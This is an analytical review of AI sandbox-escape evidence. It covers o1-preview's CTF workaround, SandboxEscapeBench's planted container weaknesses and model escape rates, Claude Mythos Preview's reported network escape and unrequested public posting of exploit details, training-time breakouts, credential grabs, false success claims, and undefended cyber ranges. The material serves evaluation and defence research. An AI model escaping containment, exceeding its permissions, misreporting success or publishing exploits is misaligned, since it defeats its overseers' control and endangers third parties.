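The evidence for persistence and resourcefulness is fairly good. To get the flag, o1 had to keep going after a connection failed, look for the cause, recognise an interface it had not been looking for and, once the repair had failed, think of another use for that interface. It also needed some working knowledge of how administrators run containers.

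Other results in the system card support this. OpenAI found both o1 models better than GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, at dividing a hacking task into parts and revising a plan that had failed. It also reported that most of the CTF solutions the o1 models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, a model used a simple technique instead of the advanced one the task was built around. Because this tendency appears across many challenges, it is better evidence than a single striking run. It was uneven, though, as OpenAI also lists failing to change strategy among the models' weaknesses.

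The result is poor evidence of escape skill. The model had to find the interface and understand what it was, but it did not have to discover or exploit a software flaw. Getting the flag hardly distinguishes an expert attacker from a patient system administrator with no experience of attacking systems, because both would have succeeded. In 2026, Marchand and colleagues put exposed control interfaces in the easiest of their five classes, for escapes that would take a professional under ten minutes.

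The ordinary CTF results are a better guide to o1-preview's skill as an attacker, and they were modest. The final version solved 43% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low, the bottom of its four levels, and the event did not change that rating.

According to OpenAI, planning and backtracking had long been bottlenecks in using AI for hacking. By the standards of 2024, it was therefore notable that o1-preview recovered from a dead end without help, even though the way out was easy. The recovery showed a new ability to keep working on a problem, but a harder sandbox might still have stopped the model.

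The event is also weak evidence that the model was inclined to seek power or ignore limits. OpenAI had given it a hacking exercise, which involves scanning a network and taking control of machines. A model that obeyed every restriction might have done the same unless it had been told that the host was out of bounds, and OpenAI's account mentions no such instruction. ZME Science suggested that models like o1 will try to escape if they think it helps with a task. To test that, an evaluator would have to state the limit clearly and see whether the released version of the model crossed it, because safety training could change the result.

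### Counts, comparisons and expert time

OpenAI could have made the event much more informative by reporting how often it happened. Each version of a model made 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges, or at least 1,200 attempts. OpenAI tested both o1 models before and after safety training, for a total of at least 4,800 attempts, and described this one because it was noteworthy. The most useful figure would be o1-preview's success rate in the attempts where the target was down and the interface was open. Getting the flag in nearly all of them would mean that it could reliably work around the problem, while getting it once in 12 would mean that it usually gave up and that the published attempt was a lucky exception.

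Testing other models with the same two faults would have provided a baseline. ZME Science wrote that the malfunction would have stopped most models. This may be true, but it is a guess. OpenAI was well placed to test it, since GPT-4o and o1-mini had taken the same set of challenges. If GPT-4o had stopped at the failed connection, the case for a real advance in persistence would be stronger. If it had also found the interface and got the flag, the event would have shown little about o1-preview in particular.

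A further run could have tested whether the models differed in finding the interface or in using it. If GPT-4o failed unaided but succeeded once told that the interface was there, the difference would lie in finding it. Marchand and colleagues later found that smaller models often do about as well as larger ones on the most direct escapes through misconfigurations. This is only a hint that using such an interface takes little skill, because they tested newer models and told them to escape.

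Measuring how long experts take would have helped to establish the difficulty of the whole task. Timing should start at the failed connection, because much of what o1-preview did came before it reached the interface. The ten-minute rating is for a professional who already knows that the goal is to escape a container. Someone who expects to attack a particular machine and finds it missing first has to work out that the test is broken. Timing a few professionals under the same conditions would have shown whether that takes minutes or hours.

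OpenAI released the full o1 model on 5 December 2024. The *o1 system card* (2024) reports that OpenAI did not observe the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview. OpenAI had also updated its evaluation methods. Under the new methods, o1-preview's score rose from 43% to 50% on the high-school challenges, from zero to 25% on the college ones and from 7.3% to 16% on the professional ones. OpenAI called these differences slight and attributed them to the change in method, but a rise from zero to 25% is large for a change in the test.

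The same change makes it hard to interpret the absence of reward hacking. The full o1 may have been less prone to take such routes, or OpenAI may have repaired the targets and closed the interface, in which case even o1-preview could not have repeated its success.

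## SandboxEscapeBench: escape tests of graded difficulty

The opening that o1-preview used was an accident, so nobody had rated its difficulty in advance. In SandboxEscapeBench, which UK AISI and University of Oxford researchers released in March 2026, the designers planted the weaknesses deliberately, and human experts estimated how hard each one was to exploit.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

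Marchand and colleagues based every task on a publicly known weakness with a demonstrated exploit. Of the 18 tasks, four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the software that runs a single container, or the permissions it grants, and six concern the kernel. They left out unknown flaws because the set of such flaws keeps changing, and they wanted a fixed set of tasks so that scores would be comparable.

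In most tasks, the model has administrator rights inside the container. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. To succeed, it must submit the exact text of the flag, which is stored on the outer virtual machine. This strict rule proved necessary because DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, claimed success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. Scoring based on its claims would have placed it among the best models in the test.

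The outer sandbox has to be harder to escape than the inner one. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) extends this to security tests in general, saying that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library and the test runs on an ordinary Linux system, a model may find it easier to escape the container than to find a flaw in the library. The outer virtual machine in SandboxEscapeBench had no known vulnerabilities. That is less reassuring now than it was in March because agents have since found new bugs in virtual machines, as *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) points out.

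To check that each task worked, the designers also ran the benchmark after giving the model their reference solution. If a model fails even then, the task or the testing software is faulty. This check would have detected a target that never started, like the one in o1-preview's exercise, if the fault was already present when the check ran.

### How the experts rated the tasks

One security expert gave each task a difficulty level from 1 to 5, based on the estimated time a professional would need. The estimates assume someone who has experience with container escapes, knows that escape is the goal, can look things up online and takes a fairly direct route.

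| Level | Tasks | Kind of escape | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfiguration that can be used directly | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | Well-known technique that needs little searching | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | Specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | Complex known flaw that needs research or several phases | 30 minutes to about 1 hour |
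| 5 | 3 | Kernel flaw or sophisticated flaw in container software | 1 to 2 hours |

Three of the level 3 tasks have longer time estimates than either level 4 task, so the levels must also reflect the kind of work involved.

Two more experts then rated all 18 tasks without seeing the first set of ratings. Marchand and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for this purpose:

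α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more than they would by chance. The version used here counts a gap of two levels as worse than a gap of one. The result was 0.816, so the experts disagreed about 18% as much as they would have by chance. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is reliable.

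Each pair of experts gave the same difficulty level to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, although most of their other ratings were one level apart. In one case, the first expert put one task at level 3 and another at level 5, and the third expert reversed the two levels. The ratings are therefore good enough to compare groups of tasks, but they only weakly support claims that depend on a single task's level.

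Agreement also doesn't make the estimates correct, because three experts can share a mistake. In the timed tests for UL 437 locks, someone attacks the lock, but Marchand and colleagues report no timed attempts by humans, so nobody has checked whether a "two-hour" escape takes two hours.

Researchers who test AI hacking often grade tasks by how long they take a human. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) applied this method to five sets of cybersecurity tasks and fitted curves from item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. In June 2025, the best models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human about six minutes. The weaknesses Peters lists include the human time estimates and the limit of one attempt per task for each model.

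### Results by level

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, running each one five times per task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They later added newer models, marked with an asterisk in the table, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in an escape.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
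|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5* | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
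| GPT-5.4 Pro* | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview* | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

In the original test, escape rates fell as the rated difficulty rose, as intended. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, about 40% of the time at level 3, and, in the first analysis, never at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models managed some of the easiest escapes and almost nothing above level 2. An escape at level 3 therefore rules out most of these models, while an escape at level 1 rules out few.

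The ratings worked less well within level 3. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in nearly every run at the same three tasks and failed every run at the other four, so the level mixed tasks that were easy for these models with tasks they failed every time. If all seven tasks were equally hard for a model with a 40% success rate, it would fail all five runs at a given task only 8% of the time, and the chance of that happening on four or more of the seven would be about one in a thousand.

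The time a human expert would need does not explain which tasks the models solved. Two of the three tasks that both models solved would take an expert an estimated one to two hours, longer than the estimates for three of the four that neither solved, so expert time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. One plausible reason is that an expert spends much of that time reading about a flaw already described in the model's training data.

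The small number of runs also limits what can be concluded when a model never escapes. When a model fails all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 0% to 43%. Level 4 has ten runs per model, and zero successes there still gives an interval of 0% to 28%. The test could easily miss a model that escapes one time in five, a rate that would be a serious concern for anyone relying on the sandbox.

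GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 but escaped about half as often. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals could also explain the drop, since about 46% of its runs contained them, often as requests for authorisation. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 almost never refused and kept trying until their budgets ran out, so their failures are better evidence of a lack of skill.

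### Hints and token budgets

An escape requires a model to find a weakness and then exploit it. To separate these two skills, Marchand and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 after telling them what the weakness was. Within the first 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models greatly, so finding the weakness was the main obstacle at that stage. With larger token budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings while searching, and that a hint made it stop searching too soon.

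When Opus 4.5 failed a hard task without a hint, it could often have exploited the weakness if someone had pointed it out, so such a failure doesn't by itself show that the model lacked the skill to exploit it.

Averaged over all the tasks, the success rate also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford plenty of them. At the much larger limit of 50 million tokens that UK AISI uses in other cybersecurity tests, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

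Two tasks differ in a way the average doesn't show. In one level 3 task, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the model needs to do a certain amount of work and can't succeed if it is stopped earlier. In one level 2 task, successful runs ranged from short to long. An attacker would do better with long runs on the first task and many short runs on the second.

A difficulty rating is incomplete without a token budget. UK AISI tracks a model's "horizon", the task length in human time at which its success rate drops below 50%, and warns that the result depends on how many tokens the model may use. Marchand and colleagues add that failure at one budget does not rule out success at a larger one. Any report that a sandbox held is likewise limited to the token budget tested.

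### The update, and two figures for one model

Within two months of the benchmark's publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 18 tasks at least once, leaving almost nothing to measure in the strongest model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, better known for a reported escape from a different sandbox, on 7 April 2026, less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. By comparison, Marchand and colleagues note that models took about 18 months to go from solving roughly 10% of Cybench, an older set of hacking tasks, to solving 82%.

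To show the improvement, the paper says that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples, although an earlier passage puts its overall success at 49%. The two figures almost certainly count different things. The 49% is the share of runs that succeeded, 44 out of 90. The 56% matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 out of 18, and that is also how the paper counts Mythos Preview's 100%. (The 52% in the table above is again a share of runs, but it leaves out six runs that have no score.)

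| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 49% or 52% | 84% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 56% | 100% |

The second measure gives higher scores. A model that succeeds in 20% of its runs has a 67% chance of at least one success in five. Mythos Preview solved one level 4 task only once, and that counts as much towards its 100% as a level 1 task it solved every time. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing the 49% for Opus 4.5 with the 100% for Mythos Preview mixes them and makes the gap look larger than it was.

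The tenth task counted in the 56% is at level 5. The full results list two successes in five runs for Opus 4.5 on this task, but the main text reports none at that level. The designers also found Opus 4.5 using an unintended route in this task. Marchand and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If the two successes came by that route, Opus 4.5 solved 9 tasks as intended, or 50%.

The newer models were also given 40 times as many tokens, and the published comparison includes no run of Opus 4.5 with that budget. Some of the improvement from 52% to 84% is therefore due to the larger budget, but probably not all of it, because Opus 4.6 had the same budget as Mythos Preview and reached only 66%.

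### Four ways around the planted weakness

Two of the four unintended routes that models found during development used default login details that were still active on the outer virtual machine. A model that logged in this way could read the flag without attacking the container. One model recalled from its training that a default key was public and where to find it.

This misconfiguration was in the layer meant to be the stronger one. Because it did not depend on the weakness the designers had planted, it could have allowed an escape from any task built on the same virtual machine, making a level 5 escape closer to level 1 in difficulty. The designers disabled password logins and had the system replace the default key with a new one.

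The other two routes appeared in level 5 tasks. The designers had to install an old kernel to plant a particular flaw, and old kernels have other known flaws. In both tasks, a model found one that was easier to use than the planted flaw. The designers removed an unneeded kernel feature in one task and withdrew a permission in the other.

One of these cases shows that the difficulty of exploiting a flaw depends on the setup around it. The easier flaw that Opus 4.5 used in the level 5 task also has its own level 3 task, where the remaining steps to the flag are different, and Opus 4.5 failed that task in all five runs. Evaluators who rate a sandbox by its worst known flaw can therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard it is to escape.

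Marchand and colleagues read the records of successful runs, and later also used another model to help search for successes that differed from the reference solution. That model sometimes refused to judge a record because it classed the content as harmful. These refusals were concentrated on tasks with dangerous-looking exploits, so the automatic check had gaps where a human reader would most want it to work.

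Unlike most evaluators, the designers knew exactly which route a model was meant to take. When a test has no planted weakness, people reading the records have no intended route to compare a successful escape with.

### Crashes

Crashes, the opposite fault, occurred in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and typically came early in a run. Of 75 crashes among the newer models, 18 brought down the virtual machine and the rest disabled the container or the software around it.

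The strong sandbox from the lock-picking comparison shows how much unintended routes and crashes weaken the evidence. A skilled model escapes it 30% of the time and an unskilled one 1% of the time, and the observer again starts with a 50% belief that the model is skilled. In the first case, someone has left open an easy route that any model finds half the time. In the second, that route is closed, but the sandbox crashes in half of all runs before the model can finish.

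| Fault in the setup | Belief in skill after an escape | Belief in skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 41% |
| Unintended route, found half the time | 56% | 41% |
| Crash, half the time | 97% | 46% |

The unintended route makes an escape almost useless as evidence of skill unless somebody reads the record to see how it happened, but it doesn't change how much can be learned from a failure. The crashes make only failures less informative.

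The table is based on the assumption that skilled and unskilled models are equally likely to cause crashes, which is probably untrue. Marchand and colleagues saw no crashes in the original test and believe that the weaker models seldom got far enough into a complex exploit to cause one. If so, a crash is weak evidence of skill. It is also a sign of clumsiness, since a careful attacker tries not to crash the machine.

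Readers can still estimate how much the crashes could have affected the results. The published scores count every crashed run as a failure, so they are lower bounds. The upper bounds assume that every crashed run would have succeeded in a sturdier sandbox. The resulting ranges are 84% to 100% for Mythos Preview, 66% to 88% for Opus 4.6 and 64% to 81% for GPT-5.5. The ranges for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap slightly, although reversing their order would take an unusual pattern of crashes.

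Crashes may also explain why Mythos Preview, oddly, did much worse at level 4 than at level 5. Seven of its 14 crashes came in the two level 4 tasks, and every run there that did not crash succeeded. Both tasks use Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, and 21 of the 75 crashes took down some part of it. The level 4 tasks may therefore be more fragile than difficult. The other newer models also did worse at level 4, scoring zero there and between 33% and 47% at level 5, but the paper does not break their crashes down by level.

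### Known flaws, no defenders and a low ceiling

SandboxEscapeBench measures what a model can do when a sandbox has a weakness. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) treats this as a separate question from how many weaknesses a sandbox has and how easily an attacker can reach them. Even a 100% score doesn't mean a model can escape a well-configured container with up-to-date software. UK AISI reported that every successful escape in the original test used an already disclosed weakness. The benchmark therefore provides no direct evidence about whether a model could find an unknown flaw, as it would need to do to escape a sandbox with no known ones.

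*AgentEscapeBench*, a separate benchmark from safety-research, has models build working exploits against real sandbox products, including some that SandboxEscapeBench doesn't cover. It then runs each exploit in a fresh virtual machine to see whether it works. The resulting grid of models against sandboxes can show that one sandbox is harder than another for the same model, without an expert having to guess the difficulty first.

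SandboxEscapeBench also has no defenders watching for suspicious activity, so a model doesn't need to avoid detection. In a monitored system, some of the successful runs would probably have set off an alarm before the model reached the flag. The models also worked with simple software, without web search or memory between runs, and Marchand and colleagues expect that better tools could raise their scores. These two limits bias the scores in opposite directions, and the benchmark cannot show which effect is larger.

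The lack of defenders is also one reason such tests stop distinguishing between models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI predicts that undefended test environments will no longer be challenging enough to separate the strongest models, and plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It already has one harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The score for each run is the number of steps completed, so the test can separate two models even when neither finishes.

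Models were bound to reach the top of a scale that ends at two hours quickly. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that rate, a model family that can just manage ten-minute tasks reaches two-hour tasks in about 17 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in that set even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Without the limit, the institute could no longer have reliably estimated the length of the tasks they could complete.

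SandboxEscapeBench is still a useful scale for weaker models, and evaluators can use its easy tasks to check whether a cheap model could have made a given kind of escape. The public tasks mostly show a minimum level of skill for models as strong as Mythos Preview. UK AISI has kept a private set of tasks for its own use, which also helps in case future models have seen the public tasks and their solutions during training.

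## Claude Mythos Preview: an escape reported with few details of the sandbox

Experts had rated the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, but Anthropic has published very little about the sandbox in Claude Mythos Preview's better-known escape. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released when it announced the model in April, devotes one paragraph and two footnotes of its more than 240 pages to the escape.

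### The escape and its limits

The escape happened during an automated audit, in which one model, the investigator, plays a user and tries to provoke surprising behavior in the model under test. The investigator told an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview to try to escape a secured sandbox computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. Anthropic had meant the computer to reach only a small number of predetermined services. The model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit", gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites.

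According to a footnote, the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. In this test the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so Anthropic does not count the event as a full escape from containment.

The barrier that failed was therefore the network restriction. Nothing in the account suggests that the model took over a kernel or got past a hypervisor. SandboxEscapeBench puts its flag on the machine outside the container, so it tests a different boundary, and its scores are only a loose guide to how hard this escape was.

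Some retellings have added to the event. The exploit was most likely the escape itself, but Futurism wrote that the model broke free and then developed the exploit, as if these were two achievements. Anthropic's wording can be read this way because it reports the success before it describes the exploit. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026), a paper on checking sandboxes before use, lists the email among the things the model did without instruction, although the simulated user had asked for a message. It also adds an attempt to hide the evidence. Anthropic reports concealment by earlier versions of the model, but in other incidents.

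### What the account leaves out

| Detail | What Anthropic has published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A secured computer, separate from the system running the model | Whether it was a container or a virtual machine, and how up to date its software was |
| Network rule | Access to a few predetermined services | Which services, and what enforced the limit |
| Weakness | An exploit with several steps | Whether it used a misconfiguration, a known flaw or an unknown one |
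| Attempts | Rates for similar behavior in training | How often the model tried and failed in the audit |
| Help | The investigator asked for the escape | Whether the investigator also gave hints |
| Other models | No result for this sandbox | Whether an older model would have escaped too |
| Expert time | No estimate | How long a professional would have needed |

The only description of difficulty is "moderately sophisticated," which is not tied to any scale. It might describe a level 2 or a level 4 task on SandboxEscapeBench.

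The audit's design makes the number of escape attempts especially uncertain. Anthropic runs about 2,300 investigations on each model it audits this way, and each may contain dozens of conversations because the investigator can rewind or restart them. Most of these conversations presumably had nothing to do with escaping, but the model may have got out on the first request or the fiftieth.

In the same document, Anthropic gave far more detail about another security test, in which models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. It reported that there were 250 trials, each starting from one of 50 categories of crash, and that the setup left out the browser's own sandbox. It also reported how two older Claude models did. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. This test is much better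 evidence of skill at exploiting software than the escape is.

The best clue to the cause of the escape is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report from the same day. Citing the system card's account, Anthropic wrote that its sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in a way that an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview could use to escape. A misconfiguration is therefore the most likely explanation, although Anthropic did not say that this particular sandbox was misconfigured. It added that it was increasingly using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and so thought the model's future escape attempts were somewhat likely to fail. Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure covers different incidents, and Anthropic says Claude did not deliberately try to escape in any of them.

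### The same technique in training

The model had also bypassed network restrictions during training. According to Anthropic, it did so to download data that gave it a shortcut to its assigned task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as in the audit.

Roughly one attempt in five therefore worked, though Anthropic rounded both figures, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 33%. This is the closest thing to a published measurement of how hard the escape was. It suggests that escaping was not trivial, since almost every attempt would then have succeeded. But the measurement is rough, because some of the failures may have come from other techniques or from training environments that did not have the weakness.

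The success rate of a weaker model would make the figure much more useful. Suppose that a skilled model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and that an observer again starts with a 50% belief that the model is skilled. What one successful attempt shows then depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has published:

| Weaker model's success rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in skill after an escape |
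|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 2 | 67% |
| 1% | 20 | 95% |

Anthropic could have supplied that number by running Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, in the same sandbox.

The training figures raise another problem, because they suggest the model may have had practice at escaping. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training involved on the order of 100 million episodes. A success rate of 0.01% would mean about 10,000 breakouts onto the internet. Because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, the post suggests, with about 70% confidence, that these breakouts made the model noticeably better at hacking.

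One commenter on the post objected that skill at hacking needs no special explanation in a model that is good at programming. Another accepted that rewarding breakouts would make a model more likely to attempt them but doubted that it would make the model better at them. A third found it odd that the rate had stayed so low if the breakouts had earned rewards. A commenter whom others treated as an Anthropic employee objected to the post's original description of the model as hacking Anthropic itself. This commenter wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the model had never run code on the company's infrastructure outside its sandbox.

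A narrower version of the argument survives most of these objections and still affects how we read the escape. A model that was rewarded in training for using a particular weakness doesn't need to discover it again in an audit. It is unclear how much practice the audited version had, and the low rate suggests that training did not strongly reinforce the habit. Still, an escape by a familiar route is weaker evidence of general skill than the same escape by a model that has never seen the sandbox.

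### Skill, a weak sandbox or bad conduct

People have drawn different conclusions from the escape, and Anthropic's documents partly support each one. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* treats the escape as evidence of skill, arguing that the model escaping containment is no longer speculation. Anthropic likewise wrote that the success demonstrated a potentially dangerous capability for getting around its safeguards.

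The objection to this reading is that the escape shows only that the model could leave that sandbox. Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, produced better evidence of whether it could escape others. They found an early version of Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations. In a harder test, it failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The testers knew the state of the sandboxes they were using, so both results can be interpreted. Together they suggest that the early version could reliably exploit mistakes in a sandbox's setup but could not, within the testers' token limit, escape a sandbox without known flaws.

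*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* focuses on the sandbox and proposes that developers check their sandbox infrastructure with Z3, a program that tests logical statements, before they put a model inside. The paper sensibly makes no claim about how the model got out, because Anthropic never published the class of weakness. This limits the argument, since such a check helps only if it covers the kind of fault the sandbox had. Even if the sandbox was weak, the escape may also have taken skill.

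Others treat the escape mainly as a finding about conduct. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* refers to the posting of the exploit and does not mention the breakout. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses the event as an example of reckless and unauthorised action. That is fair for the posting but less so for the escape, which the simulated user had asked for. Anthropic also filed the event under alignment rather than cybersecurity, with a heading about leaking information.

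This view is attractive because it doesn't seem to depend on the sandbox. However easy the escape was, the model used its new access to do something nobody had requested. The rest of the system card suggests that this was part of a pattern. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, including some in which the model obtained login details that staff had deliberately kept from it. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, were often ineffective, and were most common when the model lacked the access a task needed or when something had broken. In 2024, o1-preview had similarly started searching after its target failed.

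The setup also affects how serious the model's conduct was. Publishing the weakness could have put many organisations at risk if it was an unknown flaw in a widely used product, but would have helped hardly anyone else if it was a setting peculiar to Anthropic. It is also uncertain whether the model believed the websites were real, and it would be less culpable if it thought they were simulated. In Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, the final version privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. A sounder sandbox would have hidden the model's tendency to publish such details, because the model could not have posted anything without internet access.

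On balance, the posting is the most informative part of the story. The escape is better evidence of a fault in Anthropic's network restriction than of a jump in the model's skill, for which there are better sources.

### UK AISI's simulated company networks

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

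The model did less well on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. It never completed the range, but UK AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Any failed test calls for the same caution, since the model may have stopped before reaching the part that tests the skill in question.

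In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because the earlier version's 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 11% to 60%, and the newer version's 6 with a rate of 31% to 83%. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that the newer version was better. They also mean that "Mythos Preview" refers to several models of different ability. No published range results are known to come from the version that emailed the researcher, which was earlier than the final one.

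Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Results on The Last Ones partly support them, as GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested. Other tests show a gap between the two models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of previous Claude models, but its lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the test.

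Once independent tests have shown that a model is a capable attacker, an escape is mainly evidence about how well the sandbox was built. Suppose the range results have already made an observer 95% sure that the model is skilled, and the observer thinks a weak sandbox and a strong one are equally likely. With the probabilities from the lock-picking comparison, news of the escape raises the observer's belief in the model's skill only to 96%, but raises the belief that the sandbox was weak from 50% to 78%.

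### Networks with nobody watching

Like SandboxEscapeBench, UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders. They also lack some of the defensive software that real companies often run. Models are not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert, and they start with network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access, but AISI could not tell from the test whether it could attack well-defended ones.

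This gap is large because the attack is long. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of alerting defenders, who then stopped the attack, an attacker that never made a technical mistake would still finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32). A model that finishes 30% of its attempts on an undefended network would finish about 6%. With a 10% chance of detection per step, even the flawless attacker would finish only 3% of the time. Real defenders are slower and less consistent than this example assumes, and a single step may involve hundreds of commands, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

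Defenders also change which skill the test measures. Trying everything quickly is the best strategy on an undefended network, but a slower attacker that leaves fewer traces may do better when defenders are watching, so the ranking of two models could reverse. A model that was easy to detect in an undefended test might be stealthier elsewhere, since it had no reason to hide its activity in the test. With little extra work, evaluators could get a first estimate of how detectable a model is by logging which actions would have triggered an ordinary alarm while letting the run continue.

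Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already noted that CTF exercises represent defensive monitoring poorly, and described plans for ranges that would include defensive tools. The two ranges that Mythos Preview faced in 2026 were larger and more realistic than CTF exercises but still had no active defenders.

### Later tests with stronger defences

UK AISI has since built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off. An older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.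 If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs contained the same error, its failures show that the head start was not enough by itself for a fairly recent model to solve the range. Anthropic's account of the April escape lacks this kind of baseline.

The security company Irregular measures evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately from attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, against 51%. A test without defenders would not have shown that evasion had barely improved. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

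Other researchers have put an active opponent into the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses simulated organisations with central monitoring, including a company network of about 20 machines. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when an automated defender closed off connections and changed the rules during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. Alias Robotics built that defender and has an interest in its success, but the wide range shows that the quality of the defence can decide whether the same kind of attack nearly always fails or works about half the time.

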